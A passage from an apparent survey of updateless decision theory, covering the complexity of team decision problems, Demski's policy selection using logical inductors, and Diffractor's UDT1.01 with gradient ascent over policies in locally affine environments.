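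A longer paper with the same title, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, shows that the problem remains NEXP-complete for two agents even if their observations together always reveal the whole state. Without a final time step, planning is undecidable even for a single agent with partial information, which means that no algorithm can solve every case. The team problem includes the single-agent problem, so it is undecidable too, and so is the policy search for a version of UDT1.1 that must handle such environments.

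A team problem can be converted into a single-agent one by treating a whole rule from observations to actions, called a *prescription*, as one option. UDT1.1 similarly treats a policy as a single choice. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that such conversions are exact but exponential in the space of prescriptions.

### Special cases and weaker goals

Some restricted team problems are much easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify classes whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P. They consider teams in which each member's actions affect only its own part of the world, each member's observations depend only on that part, or the team is trying to reach a specified goal. Two of their algorithms efficiently find the best policy for some goal-directed problems. They also find that letting members communicate can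 improve the team's results but does not change the worst-case complexity of any class they study.

In other cases, the best policy has a simple form. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Radner showed that if all the random quantities are normally distributed and the loss is quadratic, some optimal policy is a linear function of the observations. A team can then search for a few coefficients instead of a separate action for every observation. By the same reasoning, a UDT agent in such a problem would not need to list its policies.

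Accepting a nearly optimal policy does not always make the search tractable. Chu and Halpern state that finding a joint strategy within a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff is also NP-complete. In the 3SAT game, such a strategy would satisfy nearly as many clauses as possible.

A locally optimal policy is a more modest goal. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that finding an approximate equilibrium of the common-payoff game is complete for a class called CLS, at least when no observation recurs within a run and the agent can easily compute a lower bound on how often it reaches each observation it reaches at all. Many problems in CLS involve finding a point that small changes cannot improve. No problem in CLS is NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most theorists doubt, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm for all of them. Deciding whether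 any equilibrium reaches a given expected utility, however, is NP-hard. An agent that gives up on the best policy may therefore have an easier search, but it loses any general guarantee about how good its policy will be.

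## 2016 to 2018: choosing a policy after a short period of reasoning

UDT1.1 assumes that the agent can work out the expected utility of every policy before it looks at its input. A real agent would have to calculate for a long time and would learn mathematical facts along the way. Between 2016 and 2018, several researchers asked whether an agent should be updateless about those facts too. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski proposed that the agent reason briefly, then choose a policy that specifies how to use everything it works out later.

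### What an agent learns by thinking

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an imaginary player, Alexei, who can hold an entire video game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but he is certain what the buttons would do in any particular game. UDT1.1 likewise assumes that the agent may be unsure which world program it is in but can work out how each program would run under each policy.

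Real agents also face logical uncertainty. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th digit of π. A sensible answer gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10, even though mathematicians have not proved that the digits of π occur equally often. Someone who calculated the digit would learn something new without receiving any outside signal.

The result of a calculation can therefore play the same role as an observation. An agent that is updateless about mathematics needs a policy that covers every result its thinking might produce, including impossible results, because it does not yet know which are impossible. Suppose an agent in the earlier ten-step problem, with two observations and two actions, also learned the answer to one yes-or-no mathematical question at each step. The number of histories would rise from 1,023 to 349,525, and the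 number of policies would have more than 105,000 digits. To compare those policies, the agent would need further calculations, whose results the policies would not cover.

In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Scott Garrabrant, a decision theory researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave another reason why the mathematical case is harder. In the simple models where researchers can define an updateless agent, the agent knows all of logic from the start. It chooses a function from inputs to actions, which its later selves can follow without thinking. An agent with limited computation, however, becomes more capable over time. Its early self is too small to hold a table that covers every logical observation, so it has to choose a complicated program instead. In doing so, it hands control to a more powerful agent that it does not understand.

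Garrabrant compared this to a person trying to direct an AI more capable than they are. An agent whose earlier and later selves never conflict needs a single "center of control" throughout. This center has to be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the much more powerful later agent has to keep working on its behalf. He did not propose a way to build one.

### Bargaining over a digit of pi

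In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Dai had already asked whether an agent should ignore mathematical knowledge. In the problem, one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many staples as possible. Omega gives one of them control of a universe, and the millionth digit of π determines which one.

| Millionth digit | Agent in control | What the universe can produce |
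|---|---|---|
| Even | staples agent | 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples |
| Odd | paperclip agent | 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples |

Omega tells the paperclip agent that the digit is odd, and the agent confirms this by calculating it. The staples agent then asks for control, arguing that both would have agreed to swap before either of them knew the digit. The deal would have given the paperclip agent a ½ chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of a ½ chance of 10^10. Dai asked how far this reasoning should go, and whether an agent must also honour deals it would have made if it had not known that 1 + 1 = 2.

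One commenter thought the paperclip agent should keep control, because both agents can calculate the digit and agree that the even case does not exist, so the staples agent has nothing to offer in return. A coin toss would be different, because both results could have happened. Another participant asked what the agent should do if Omega explained the arrangement before the agent could calculate the digit, and offered to rewrite its decision algorithm. The agent would then want to become one that hands over control. The first commenter changed his mind twice and ended up unsure. Learning the digit seemed to make the agents worse off whatever the digit was, which he thought could not be right.

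A third commenter restated the problem as a version of counterfactual mugging in which the parity of the millionth digit replaces the coin. Suppose an AI that cannot calculate the digit has to write a successor program that can. It only has to decide whether the successor should pay if Omega asks. Making it pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. If the AI gives each parity a probability of ½, it values this bet at $4,950, as with the original coin. It therefore writes a successor that pays, even though the successor will be able to prove that the digit is odd. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) takes up the same argument.

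The argument needs an earlier moment at which the AI did not know the digit. One commenter on the 2012 post pointed out that if the "coin" were a statement as simple as 1 ≠ 1, no earlier version of the agent would have accepted the bet. How Omega chooses the question also matters. A commenter on Dai's bargaining problem thought that the agent should cooperate if Omega had picked the digit's position at random, but not necessarily if Omega had searched for an odd digit.

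Another suggestion in that thread was to start from the programmer's own uncertainty. A programmer who knows the first digit of π but not the millionth would build an AI that honours deals about the millionth and ignores deals about the first. Participants at a MIRI workshop in September 2013 were still trying out ideas on a variant of Dai's problem, according to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*. All of these proposals needed an account of what an agent believes about mathematics before it finishes calculating.

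### Logical inductors

Garrabrant and several colleagues supplied such an account in 2016. A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It works like a prediction market. Each day, it sets prices between $0 and $1 for a number of statements, and each price is the probability it gives that statement. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Programs called *traders* buy and sell shares while a theorem prover gradually proves more statements. The inductor has to set its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

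Suppose the inductor kept charging $0.30 for the statement "this digit is 7" about digits of π that it could not yet calculate. If about a tenth of those digits are 7s, a trader that sold one share in each statement would receive $0.30 per share and pay out $0.10 on average, for a gain of $0.20. To stop this, the inductor has to lower its price to about $0.10. Once it has calculated a digit, the price for that digit's statement moves close to $0 or $1.

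Garrabrant then worked on a logically updateless version of Dai's theory. He defined a *universal inductor*, which *Doubts about Updatelessness* explains as a logical inductor that receives no facts. The agent conditions on mathematical facts as it would on ordinary evidence, so it can still consult the beliefs it had without them. Demski's proposal instead uses a logical inductor at two times.

### Demski's algorithm

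The agent faces a series of decision problems, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and has n days of the inductor's reasoning available for problem n. It also has a function f that determines how long it reasons before choosing a policy. Demski's example is f(n) = log(n). The agent handles problem n as follows:

1. Run the inductor for f(n) days.
2. For each policy in a limited set, find the expected utility the inductor predicts if the agent follows that policy.
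3. Select the policy with the highest value. On rare occasions, select a policy at random instead.
4. Run the inductor until day n.
5. Give the day-n beliefs to the selected policy, and take the action it returns.

The policies are programs that take a set of beliefs as input. One candidate takes whichever action looks best on day n, as an ordinary agent would. Another might always pay Omega, regardless of later beliefs about the digit. Step 3 therefore determines whether and how the agent will act on its later knowledge.

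Step 2 avoids a difficulty in Dai's original theory, where considering a different output from a deterministic program meant supposing something false. On day f(n), the inductor has not yet worked out which policy the agent will select, so it can give sensible probabilities conditional on each policy. Demski saw this as an alternative to searching for one correct theory of what would happen if the agent acted differently. A problem's structure differs at each level of computing power, and he thought some levels gave most of the answers people would want.

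If n is very large, the early inductor may not be able to reason about problem n by name, because statements that mention n are too long for the traders to have priced by day f(n). Demski instead has the inductor estimate the value of each policy in an unspecified problem x for which f(x) = f(n). If f is the base-2 logarithm, rounded down, then day 20 is used for every problem from number 1,048,576 to number 2,097,151. He expected this to do little harm, because the policy can look up the later beliefs about the actual problem when it runs.

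An agent choosing between $5 and $10 might start out believing that taking the $10 would be disastrous. It would then never take the $10, and so never find out that it was wrong. The random policies occasionally selected in step 3 give it the missing evidence. The rule for when to explore is deterministic, but Demski designed it so that the inductor cannot predict it on day f(n).

### How much smaller the search is

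Unlike UDT1.1, Demski's agent compares only the programs in its set. A single program can cover any number of histories with a short rule, so the designer can choose how many candidates there are. *Predictable Exploration*, a post that led up to the proposal, suggests that an agent could gain a lot from policies about a few key beliefs. With three yes-or-no beliefs and two actions, there are eight cases and 2^8 = 256 policies, however many steps the problem has.

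Leaving policies out saves computation, but the best policy may be among those omitted. Demski has the set grow with n so that the best policy is eventually included. The set cannot grow too fast, because the policy with the highest estimated value is often one that the inductor has overestimated, and adding many poorly understood policies makes this worse. If the set grows slowly enough, a trader has time to identify the policies near the top and profit by betting that they are overvalued, which corrects the estimates. Demski thought that a suitable growth rate existed but did not work it out.

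The agent also has to run the logical inductor. The known algorithm for this has to simulate more and more traders, and is far too slow to use in practice. Demski's version needs even more computation, because he assumes that traders whose running time grows exponentially cannot exploit the prices. His proposal shortens the list of policies that the agent compares, but it is a mathematical model that nobody could run as it stands.

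### Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher, a contributor to the early discussions of UDT, devised a version of Newcomb's problem called *Agent Simulates Predictor*, in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. In Demski's version, the agent can run its inductor for n days, while the predictor can run one for only g(n) days, where g(n) is less than n. The opaque box again holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and the transparent box holds $1,000.

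An agent that used all n days before choosing anything could calculate exactly what the predictor had done. It would then know whether the opaque box was full, and in either case it would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. The predictor cannot follow all of this reasoning, but over many problems it can learn that such an agent always takes both boxes. It then leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

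Demski's agent avoids this if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n). On day f(n), the inductor has not yet worked out what is in the box, but it can have learned that the prediction depends on the agent's policy. A policy of taking one box is then worth about $1,000,000, and a policy of taking both about $1,000. The agent selects the one-box policy, and the predictor has enough time to repeat that selection. By day n, the agent knows that the opaque box is full, but it still follows its policy and leaves the $1,000.

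The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its estimate. Suppose it fills the box whenever it estimates that the agent is at least 95% likely to take one box. The agent can then take one box just over 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise, for an average of almost $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to the probability, taking one box with probability p is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) dollars on average, so the agent does best with p = 1.

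Dai had tried to solve problems of this kind in 2011 with a theory he called UDT2, which he later posted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. A UDT2 agent chooses which program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. His main example was his earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player can simulate the first. Under UDT2, each player could turn itself into a program K, which simulates both original players and cooperates only if both turn into K within a time limit. The second player could discover that the first had become K, but would then see that it also had to become K to get cooperation.

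Paul Christiano asked in a comment on Demski's post whether policy selection could solve any problem that UDT2 could not. Demski did not think so, but he said that policy selection differs in having a precise definition and in being only mostly updateless, because of the function f.

Dai also described a problem in which the agent benefits from being hard to predict. Omega spends 10^100 computation steps predicting which of a million boxes the agent will choose, then puts $1,000,000 in every other box. The agent has 10^50 more steps than Omega but no copy of Omega's prediction program. If the agent used Demski's method and selected a policy that named a particular box, Omega could repeat the selection and leave that box empty. The agent would need a policy that used its later computation to pick a box that Omega could not predict.

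### Choosing when to stop

In the mathematical version of counterfactual mugging, the result depends on what the agent knows on day f(n) about the digit. Suppose Omega asks for the agent's $100 if the digit is odd, and pays $10,000 if the digit is even and the agent would have paid. Let p be the probability that the inductor assigns to "even" when the agent chooses its policy. If Omega predicts accurately, paying leaves the agent with an expected $10,100p and refusing leaves it with $100, so the agent commits to paying if p is above about 0.01.

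| What the agent has done by day f(n) | p | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not calculated the digit | 0.5 | 5,050 | 100 | pay |
| Found "odd" by a method that is right 99.5% of the time | 0.005 | 50.5 | 100 | refuse |
| Proved that the digit is odd | 0 | 0 | 100 | refuse |

Demski's agent therefore pays as long as the digit is too hard for the inductor to calculate by day f(n). If f grew more slowly, the agent would pay for easier digits too, but it would choose its policy with less reliable beliefs. An inductor that has run for only a few days may not have learned that Omega predicts accurately. It might also give a probability of one half to No-mega, who rewards people for refusing to pay Omega, and the agent would then refuse.

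A slow-growing function also means the agent starts to choose well later. Suppose the inductor needs 20 days to form reasonable beliefs. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent has 20 days to choose its policy from about problem 1,000,000 onwards. If f(n) is the logarithm of that logarithm, it doesn't have 20 days until problem 2^1,048,576. Demski's results concern what the agent does as n grows without limit, so a designer can't use them to choose f for a particular problem. He called the method "just a dirty trick", although he knew of no other trick that solved as many problems at once.

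Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the very start and deciding immediately how to respond. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise one. Years later, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could add another stage, using the beliefs from day f(f(n)) to decide how to use the beliefs from day f(n). Martín Soto replied that he had tried something similar. Extra stages gave more protection against learning a fact too soon, but also more power to a very early inductor that makes silly decisions.

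In Soto's view, no stopping rule works in general, because the agent will choose either too early, with too little information, or too late, with too much. A designer who knew which facts the agent should ignore could pick the right moment. But to know this, the designer would have to either think about those facts for a long time, and so learn them, or start with a lucky prior. Demski thought human intuitions about what to be updateless about should guide the designer. The two problems above support Soto's point, because the right moment comes before the inductor knows the digit in one and before it knows the prediction in the other, and these moments may be far apart.

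### Where the method succeeds and fails

Timing can also affect the outcome of other puzzles. In one, someone creates an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but prefers doing so to never existing. Demski's agent plants them if it selects its policy before it knows that it exists, but not if it already knows this from its starting axioms or first observations.

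In *XOR blackmail*, a predictor sends the agent a letter asking for money if either a rare disaster has happened or the agent will pay when it gets the letter, but not both. An agent that sees the letter may take its own payment as good news, because paying implies that there has been no disaster. If disasters happen 1% of the time, an agent with a policy of paying gets the letter and pays in the other 99% of cases, while an agent that refuses gets the letter only when there has been a disaster. Since neither policy changes the chance of a disaster, Demski's agent learns to refuse.

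He was less sure about the prisoner's dilemma. One plausible policy is to cooperate slightly more often than the agent expects the other player to, which could lead two such agents towards full cooperation. But each could gain by cooperating slightly less, so this is not an equilibrium. The result might also change greatly if the players spent different amounts of time choosing their policies.

The *Troll Bridge* problem causes more serious trouble. The agent gets 5 if it stays off a bridge and 10 if it crosses safely. If the agent crosses while following a policy it selected at random in step 3, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Crossing deliberately is therefore the best choice, but Demski argued that his agent would eventually refuse to cross.

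His argument uses *Löb's theorem*. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement S would be true if the system could prove it, then the system can prove S. Here, S is "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the inductor has a proof of S by day f(n). It then values crossing at 0 and staying off at 5, so the selected policy is to stay off.
2. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
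3. A proof of S would therefore make S true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S.
4. Once it has proved S, it stops crossing except when it explores.

Every time the agent crosses while exploring, there is an explosion, so experience appears to confirm its belief. A slower f only delays the failure, because the agent eventually finds the proof as long as f(n) keeps growing. Demski had not checked the argument in detail. Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money wanted the agent to cross. Demski expected that trader to lose its money if proofs immediately pushed prices to $1, but he agreed that someone needed to check this more carefully.

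Demski also thought that his method explained too little about how an agent can improve its own reasoning. The selected policy is fixed, even if further thought would reveal a better way of choosing policies. A policy could use the later inductor to predict what other policies would do and copy the best one, but the early inductor is not guaranteed to select such a policy. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow without coming into conflict with its earlier self, which is close to the requirement Garrabrant had named.

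*Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) separates two benefits that policy selection provides together. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent that leaves the $1,000 itself gets the $1,000,000. In counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to a possible version of the agent that the one paying no longer believes exists, so whether paying is worthwhile depends entirely on the prior. The post suggests that the two cases may need different mechanisms, and that the first may allow more objective guarantees. *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether full updatelessness is achievable, a doubt that came from considering how universal inductors would handle the mathematical mugging.

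Demski returned to the question of whether an agent would keep its own decision procedure. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents following several versions of UDT would do so. Diffractor's UDT1.01 (2024) takes a different approach, letting the agent respond to the results of its thinking without planning for all of them in advance.

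## 2024: replacing the search with small improvements to a policy

Demski's agent picks one policy from a limited list and then follows it. *UDT1.01* grew out of an attempt to help Demski and Soto turn updateless decision theory into a usable algorithm. Its agent starts with an estimate of how it tends to behave at every history, then works out which action it would benefit from taking slightly more often at its present history, without selecting a complete policy. Like UDT1.0, it considers one history at a time, and Diffractor accepted from the start that it might reach only a locally optimal policy.

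The series also narrows the range of environments. Diffractor thought work on UDT had stalled because people were trying to handle every policy-dependent environment at once. The idea of narrowing the range comes from learning theory, which studies when an algorithm can learn to do well in every case of a given class. Some classes are too broad. Suppose a learner has to find out which 10-bit strings have a certain property, and any of the 2^1,024 possible properties could be the right one. Even after seeing the answers for 1,000 of the 1,024 strings, it knows nothing about the other 24. If it can assume that the property depends on only one of the ten bits, a few well-chosen answers are enough to identify the property.

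### Environments in which each action has its own effect

Diffractor keeps the earlier model of histories and policies but lets the agent randomise, so a policy now gives a probability for each action at each history. An environment is *locally affine* if the probability of each next observation is always a constant plus a weighted sum of these action probabilities. With two actions and two observations, both numbered 0 and 1, the probability that observation 1 follows a history b is

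c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here x₁, x₂, x₃, … are the probabilities of taking action 1 at each history. The constant c and the weights depend on b but not on the policy. Changing the action at one history therefore has the same effect on what follows b, regardless of what the agent does at other histories.

Such an environment has a much shorter description. A general environment needs a separate entry for every policy, while a locally affine one needs only the effect of each history on each other history. Diffractor estimates that this reduces the description from about |A|^(|O|^n) × |O|^(n+1) numbers to about |A| × |O|^(2n+1). With two actions and two observations, the estimates are:

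| Steps | General environment | Locally affine environment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 2.7 × 10^11 | 4,096 |
| 10 | about 3.7 × 10^311 | 4,194,304 |
| 20 | a number with 315,660 digits | about 4.4 × 10^12 |

Both formulas are rounded up. With five steps there are 31 histories, and each needs 31 weights and a constant, which makes 992 numbers in total. This total still grows exponentially with the number of steps, but no longer double-exponentially.

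Diffractor distinguishes two versions of the condition. In a *strong* locally affine environment, the formula gives a valid probability for every policy. The weaker version requires only that the values for the possible observations add up to 1, so some of them may be negative or greater than 1.

The weaker version is useful because it can approximate almost any environment near a given policy, much as a tangent line approximates a curve near one point. The agent picks a default policy, calculates how a small change at each history would affect the next observation, and treats those effects as constant. For policies far from the default, the approximation may be poor and can produce impossible probabilities.

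### Measuring influence

In the formula above, the weight for a history h is how much the probability of observation 1 after b rises when the agent switches from action 0 to action 1 at h. A negative weight means the switch lowers this probability. The *influence measure* of b assigns each history the absolute value of its weight. If the weight for h is −0.03, the action at h has an influence of 0.03 on what follows b.

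In counterfactual mugging, suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability p. After tails, an agent that would have paid on heads gets the prize with probability p, and one that would have refused gets it with probability 1 − p. The action on heads therefore has an influence of 2p − 1 on what happens after tails, or 0.98 if p is 0.99. Paying is worthwhile when this influence exceeds 0.01, which matches the earlier threshold of p = 0.505.

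An action can also influence an earlier observation. In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay $10,000 on reaching town. The traveller's choice in town influences whether the lift comes. If the driver's predictions are right 99% of the time, this influence is also 0.98.

An influence matters less if the situation it affects is unlikely. With utilities between 0 and 1, Diffractor estimates that changing the action at h can alter expected utility through b by at most about the probability of reaching b times the influence of h on b.

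### Outgrowing early beliefs

An updateless agent might keep acting on foolish beliefs it held at the start. Suppose its prior includes the false belief that pulling a lever years later improves its chance of a good first observation. By the time it reaches the lever, it has already made that observation, but it still evaluates pulling the lever by the supposed effect on that observation.

Diffractor's rough test compares the probability of the present situation with the influence that the agent's action there has on the first observation. If the probability is much larger, the action's ordinary effects on what happens next will usually decide the choice. If the influence is much larger, the supposed effect on the first observation will usually decide it. Each sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million. If the agent believes that its action after one of these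 sequences has an influence of 0.01 on its first observation, the influence is about 10,000 times the probability, so this early belief will probably decide the choice.

A more demanding test asks whether such cases become rare over a lifetime. Let μ(h) be the probability of reaching h, m_b(h) the influence of the action at h on what follows b, and hᵢ the first i observations of an endless history. Diffractor suggests requiring that, for every endless history and every early situation b, the average

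(1/n) × Σ m_b(hᵢ) / μ(hᵢ)

falls to zero as n grows. The agent would then defer to its beliefs about any early situation in a shrinking fraction of its decisions. Diffractor offers this as one way to make the requirement precise and does not prove that a particular agent meets it.

Strong locally affine environments do guarantee that, for any b, the influences of all the agent's actions on what follows b add up to at most 1. This follows from comparing the policy that takes action 1 wherever the weight is positive with the policy that takes it wherever the weight is negative. The probability of observation 1 under these two policies differs by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Since both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the sum cannot exceed 1.

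The limit also restricts how often the agent defers to its starting beliefs. The agent counts as deferring when its influence on the first observation is at least as large as the probability of its situation. The expected number of times it defers is the sum of the probabilities of the situations where it does so. That sum is at most 1, because each probability is no larger than the corresponding influence and the influences sum to at most 1.

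Diffractor compares this to a "no-traps" assumption. A *trap* here is an environment like the one that rewards exactly one policy π\* and punishes every other. An agent whose prior gives this environment substantial weight may follow π\* forever, because no observation can show that a departure would have been harmless at the start. With three steps, the chance of the good outcome is the product of the seven probabilities of acting as π\* prescribes. Near π\*, a small departure at any of the seven histories reduces the product by the size of the departure, so each history has an influence of 1 and the total is 7. An affine approximation around π\* would give the good outcome a "probability" of −1 under a policy that departs from π\* at two histories, so this approximation is not strong.

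The limit on the total still allows an unlucky agent to defer forever. Suppose both observations are equally likely at every step, and all the influence on the first observation lies along the endless history of zeros. The probability of seeing i zeros in a row is 2^−i, and the influence after those zeros can also be 2^−i without the total exceeding 1. An agent that keeps seeing zeros would then defer at every step, although almost no agent would have that history.

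### The Surprise Game

Expected utility in a locally affine environment is not always a sum of separate terms, the form that would let UDT1.0 choose each output separately. Diffractor shows this with the *Surprise Game*. The agent can take a safe reward worth 0.5 or fight a monster for its resources. Fighting yields 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The probability that the monster is prepared equals p, the probability that the agent picks the fight.

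With probability 1 − p the agent gets 0.5, and with probability p × (1 − p) it wins a fight. Its expected utility is

0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = −p² + 0.5p + 0.5.

Never fighting gives an expected utility of 0.5, and always fighting gives 0. Fighting with probability ¼ is best and gives 9/16, or 0.5625. The agent fights with probability p and then wins with probability 1 − p. Each of these probabilities is affine in p, but the expected utility includes their product, which contains p².

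An agent that compares only the two fixed outputs would choose the safe reward and miss the better mixture. UDT1.0 could find the mixture here if it were able to choose a probability, because the game has only one history. That is no longer enough if there are two. Suppose the agent wakes in a red or a blue room with equal probability, and the monster in each room is prepared with the probability that the agent would fight in the other room. The expected utilities are:

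| | Safe in blue | Fight in blue |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in red | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Fight in red | 0.75 | 0 |

The best policies fight in exactly one room, as in Dai's two-copies problem. If the agent holds its behaviour in the other room fixed, it does better to fight whenever it assigns a probability below ¼ to fighting there. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.2 to fighting in each room therefore fights in both and gets 0, while one that assigns 0.3 plays safe in both and gets 0.5. The best action in one room depends on the action in the other, even though every step is still affine.

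### Gradient ascent on policies

Since separate choices can fail and searching for the best policy takes too long, Diffractor proposes *gradient ascent*. The *gradient* lists how quickly expected utility changes as the agent raises each of its action probabilities slightly. Gradient ascent works as follows:

1. Start with a default policy.
2. Calculate the gradient at that policy.
3. Shift the policy a little towards the actions that the gradient favours.
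4. Repeat from the new policy.

In the Surprise Game, the gradient is 0.5 − 2p, so raising the probability of fighting, p, increases expected utility when p is below ¼ and decreases it when p is above ¼. Suppose the agent starts at p = 0 and adds a quarter of the gradient to p at each step. Then p rises to 0.125, 0.1875 and about 0.219, halving its distance from ¼ each time. Expected utility rises from 0.5 to about 0.547, 0.559 and 0.562.

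In the two-room variant, gradient ascent ends at one of the best policies if the starting probabilities of fighting in the two rooms differ at all, because the process enlarges the difference. If they are equal, symmetry keeps them equal, and the agent ends up fighting with probability ¼ in both rooms, which gives an expected utility of 0.5625.

In the coin game with prizes of $10 and $20, the method can get stuck at the worse policy. Suppose the agent chooses $20 with probability x on heads and y on tails. Gradient ascent with very small steps leads to $20 on both when x + y starts above ⅔, and to $10 on both when it starts below. If every starting pair is equally likely, the agent reaches the better policy with probability 7/9.

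### Calculating the gradient only once

Diffractor also proposes a simpler rule that needs no repeated adjustment or random numbers. The agent calculates the gradient once, using its beliefs about what it is likely to do, and takes the action the gradient favours most. In the Surprise Game, it fights if it believes its chance of fighting is below ¼ and plays safe if it believes the chance is higher.

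This seems likely to overshoot, because the agent turns a small advantage into a definite choice. Diffractor expects accurate beliefs to correct the overshoot. Suppose a logical inductor predicts the agent's behaviour over many similar games. If the inductor kept giving fights a probability of 0.1, the agent would fight every time, and traders could profit by betting on fights. If it kept giving them 0.4, the agent would never fight, and traders could profit by betting against them. The estimate should settle very close to ¼, varying slightly to either side, with the agent fighting about a quarter of the time. The agent is deterministic, but neither it nor the inductor can tell in advance which side of ¼ the estimate will fall on.

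The result also depends on what the monster can predict. If the monster is as uncertain as the inductor, it is prepared about a quarter of the time whether or not the agent fights, and the agent averages about 0.5625. A monster with enough computing power to run the agent's calculation would be prepared exactly when the agent fights. The agent would then lose every fight and average ¾ × 0.5 = 0.375, which is worse than always playing safe.

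Diffractor does not prove that the rule reaches a good policy in general. The argument that beliefs should settle near a local optimum assumes that the inductor predicts the agent's actions well and estimates their effects correctly. A local optimum can be poor, and experience may confirm the beliefs that led to it, as when the agent takes $10 on both sides in the coin game.

Diffractor is optimistic because policies have a great many dimensions, one for each probability that the agent can adjust. With so many dimensions, a poor policy may still have some direction in which a small change improves it. Training a neural network also adjusts a huge number of quantities by following a gradient, and it often works well even though nothing guarantees the best result. This is only an analogy, and Diffractor offers no theorem about policies.

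High dimension alone does not prevent the agent from getting stuck. With ten separate coin games whose payoffs add up, the policy has 20 probabilities to adjust. Gradient ascent from a random starting point reaches the best policy in all ten games with probability (7/9)^10, or about 8%, but still earns about $178 on average out of a possible $200. If every probability starts below ⅓, however, the agent always ends with $100. Adding more games of this kind makes the best overall policy harder to reach but does not change the average share of the maximum payoff.

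The environment that rewards only π\* is harder still, because the gradient is zero at nearly all deterministic policies. If the agent instead randomises equally at every history, the gradient points towards π\*, but its size is 1/64 with three steps and 2^−1,022 with ten, which is too small for any realistic estimate to detect.

### Plannable and unplanned observations

All these methods use estimates of how the agent's actions affect expected utility, which the agent has to work out by thinking. Diffractor calls an observation *plannable* if the agent can write down in advance how it will respond to it, as it can with the result of a coin flip. An observation is *unplanned* if it affects the agent's choice without such a plan. For example, if the agent works out only when it has to decide that refusing to pay blackmailers makes blackmail 20% less common, that estimate is an unplanned observation.

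If the agent also planned for the results of these calculations, it would need further estimates, such as how much an action matters when the agent has calculated an influence of 0.03, and it would not have planned for those. A locally affine environment reduces the number of estimates, but the agent still needs some way to obtain them.

Deciding later also has an advantage. Suppose option A is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability and option B is always worth 6. An agent that chooses immediately takes B and gets 6. An agent that first calculates the value of A can take A when it is worth 10 and B otherwise, for an average of 8. In general, choosing after learning a fact gives an average at least as high as choosing before, provided the choice does not affect the probability of the fact. A plan can do equally well if it specifies a choice for each result, but the agent may not have known that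 the plan needed to do so.

Diffractor argues that, under certain assumptions, a logical inductor also comes to expect that its own decisions will be better after more thought. The most doubtful assumption is that committing to an action now is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to that action. This fails if another player can recognise a present commitment but cannot predict what the agent will do after long reflection, or if the agent has reason to expect that its later estimates will be wrong.

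Diffractor therefore sets a more modest goal than planning for everything. An agent that would have done better by ignoring its calculations is using them badly, so it should do at least as well as it would by committing to a fixed response to its plannable observations and ignoring everything else it works out.

### Choosing an algorithm for each situation

UDT1.01 applies the one-step rule at a higher level. A *metapolicy* assigns an algorithm, possibly at random, to each plannable history instead of an action. That algorithm then uses the unplanned information to select an action. Two agents with the same metapolicy can therefore act differently after the same coin toss if their calculations gave different results.

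Diffractor asked which algorithm the agent should run slightly more often at a given history. Diffractor claims that, for any metapolicy and any history, mixing in a little UDT1.01 does at least as well as mixing in the same amount of any other algorithm. UDT1.01 is mostly the one-step gradient rule applied to actions, with some extra terms that Diffractor had not expected.

The result depends on strong assumptions, which Diffractor promised to discuss later in the series. It also compares only small changes to a given policy, so it does not guarantee that the policy is the best one.

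UDT1.01 adds together several effects of an action and uses a different set of beliefs for each:

| Effect of the action | Whose beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|
| On its future | its own present beliefs |
| On its past | those of the past self whose situation the action affects |
| On a branch that did not occur | those of its latest self that did not yet know which branch would occur |

A fourth term corrects for cases where an earlier self expected the later self to misjudge a choice, in particular by overlooking the special value of committing early.

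In counterfactual mugging, the second row does not apply, because the agent's payment affects neither the coin nor anything before it. An agent that sees heads evaluates the cost of paying with its present beliefs. It evaluates the prize on tails with the beliefs it held just before it learned the result, when it still gave tails a probability of ½. Its present self would ignore the prize, because it knows the coin landed heads. A much earlier self would prefer to leave the decision to a later one that knows more but has not yet learned the result.

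These earlier beliefs influence the decision but don't determine it. If the agent discovers that giving up the $100 would now do far more harm than anyone expected, that harm can outweigh the prize on the other branch. Diffractor compares this to a promise made when one life was at stake, which it might be reasonable to break when the whole world is at stake.

### Using expected utility as a summary

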